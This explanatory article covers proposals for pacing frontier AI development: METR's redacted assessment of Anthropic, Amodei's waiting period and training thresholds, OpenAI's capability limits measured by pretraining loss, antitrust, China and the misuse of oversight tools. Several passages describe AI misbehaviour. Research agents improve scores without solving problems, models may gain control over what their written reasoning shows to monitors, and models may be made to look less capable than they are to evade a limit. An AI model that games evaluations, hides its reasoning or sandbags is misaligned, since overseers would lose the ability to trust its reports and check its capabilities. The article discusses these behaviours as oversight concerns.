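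The testing organisation METR has already tried a version of this at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Straits Times summarises the finding as models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up other developers.

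METR was free to say that Anthropic had made these cuts and to share its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore get a judgement from an organization that saw the evidence, but they can't check that judgement themselves. The secrecy is understandable, because a fully public report would have helped Anthropic's competitors. A government agency that read the complete version could check METR's reasoning without giving rivals the details.

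Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations track over time how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates compute. It expects these figures to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. Collecting them before any agreement would let people see later whether the agreement changed anything.

### A waiting period and a licence to train

In November, Amodei listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. According to Parekh, companies would have to assess a frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test it. The government could then block a release or even an internal training run.

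The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days and may lengthen the wait over time. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

If a company finishes a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves 76 days for the newest model to help build its successor. A 60-day wait leaves 30 days, and a 90-day wait leaves none. Older models could still help during the wait. The main benefit of a 14-day wait is time to test the new model before it starts changing the company's research. The rule doesn't require anyone to spend more on safety while they wait.

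Amodei considered two ways a law could pace AI development. It could cap the compute that companies use for capability research, or block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers thresholds run by a qualified agency because, Parekh reports, they reward companies for making models safer, while a cap only slows companies down.

A threshold could give companies a reason to pay for early work. In an invented example, a company expects its next model to earn $300 million a month but may not train it until it has better monitoring. Research that brings the monitoring forward by two months is then worth $600 million to the company. Without the threshold, the same research would be worth only the company's share of the cost of the accidents it prevents. If the threshold applies to every company, the one with the best monitoring also gets ahead of its rivals.

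This incentive has drawbacks. A company would want evidence that satisfies the agency, which may not show that its model is safe. AI research agents have already shown how easy it is to improve a score without solving the problem. A company would also have a reason to keep a good monitoring method secret, since publishing it would help competitors meet the threshold too. And the threshold can encourage research that takes three years only if companies believe three years in advance that the threshold will exist and that the agency will enforce it.

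### What would a capability limit measure?

Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies would agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The proposal would create an incentive similar to Amodei's threshold, but Parekh notes that OpenAI does not specify an enforcer, a role for government or a waiting period.

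Pachocki had suggested basing such limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and the test text has *N* words, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers might agree, for instance, not to go below 7 until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a certain milestone.

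In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so wouldn't count towards the limit.

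OpenAI's research on monitoring supports arguments both for and against a limit on loss. Loss tracks models' ability to reason silently, which makes them harder to oversee, but reinforcement learning can give them more control over what their written reasoning shows. A limit on loss alone could slow gains in silent reasoning but increase models' control over their written reasoning. Pachocki's proposal also includes other measurements, and which ones are chosen may matter more than the exact limit on loss.

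A company subject to a limit could also cheat by making its model look worse than it is, whereas on an ordinary benchmark it wants a high score. Someone outside the company would therefore have to choose the test text and run the test.

The table compares the main proposals. The judgements about spending are rough, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Measure | Legal force | Effect on safety spending | Binds rivals equally? |
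|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Yes; New York's from January 2027 | Small, mainly reveals information | Large developers that the laws cover |
| Illinois law | Yes; audits from 2028 | Steady demand for audits | Large developers that the law covers |
| White House Accord | None | Some, if companies comply | Six signatories, without penalties |
| Anthropic's evaluators and 14-day wait | None | Some, mainly reveals information | No, Anthropic only |
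| Amodei's proposed legislation | Not enacted | Possibly large, if safeguards decide who may train | Yes, within the country that adopts it |
| OpenAI's capability limits | None | Possibly large, for the same reason | Only if every developer joins and others can check |
| IFP's funding proposals | Not needed for donors; Congress must approve public money | Direct | No, but could make a common rule possible |

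### Competition law and the largest companies

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, which is a problem for companies that want to slow down together. Customers can't easily tell an agreement to be careful from an agreement to keep prices high. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust as a difficulty with a coordinated slowdown. Amodei also says that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. A legislature can solve the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself, since obeying the same law doesn't make companies a cartel.

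A law can still protect large companies from smaller competitors. If an annual audit cost $5 million, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. New York's revenue threshold exempts smaller developers, but it could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

The power to block training is more serious for newcomers. Parekh describes Amodei's testing and pacing principles together as close to a licence to train. Established companies would have the staff to help write the tests and the money to wait for approval. Public testbeds and published safety methods would reduce that advantage. Few newcomers can afford to train a frontier model already, so a licence would probably raise the barrier less than in an industry that is cheaper to enter.

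### Would China catch up?

An American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier. If those models kept improving at the same speed, a delay like Anthropic's six weeks across the American industry would use up about a sixth of that lead, and a one-year pause would use up all of it.

If the leading American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too. Some of their progress comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, so they would have less to copy. IFP wants the government to protect the American lead by limiting distillation and tightening controls on chips and the machines that make them. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls while seeking an agreement on safety.

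These aims partly conflict. A larger lead gives the United States more time to be careful and more to offer in negotiations. But China may see little reason to accept inspections from a country that is trying to hold back its chip industry. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, thinks an agreement could begin with the two countries alone. Such an agreement would still need tools that each country can check for itself, which is the strongest argument for funding those tools even while relations are poor.

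### Could someone misuse the tools?

The letter's supporters present the tools as an option to slow AI that governments may never use. Some critics fear that this option will become a permanent means of control, and Mowshowitz reports that many of them speak of international tyranny. One OpenAI employee who signed the letter shares part of this worry and promised to oppose a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates".

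Governments can already interfere without any of these tools. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration restricted frontier models with few rules and little transparency, according to Nolan. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process partly to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. IFP expects that an international agreement made today, without better tools, would probably require intrusive enforcement, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

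Better tools would make narrower rules possible, but they wouldn't stop a government from choosing broad ones. A network tap that reports only whether a sample of declared work followed the rules gives a government less power than a chip that needs permission to keep working, so donors and agencies that worry about misuse can fund the tap first.
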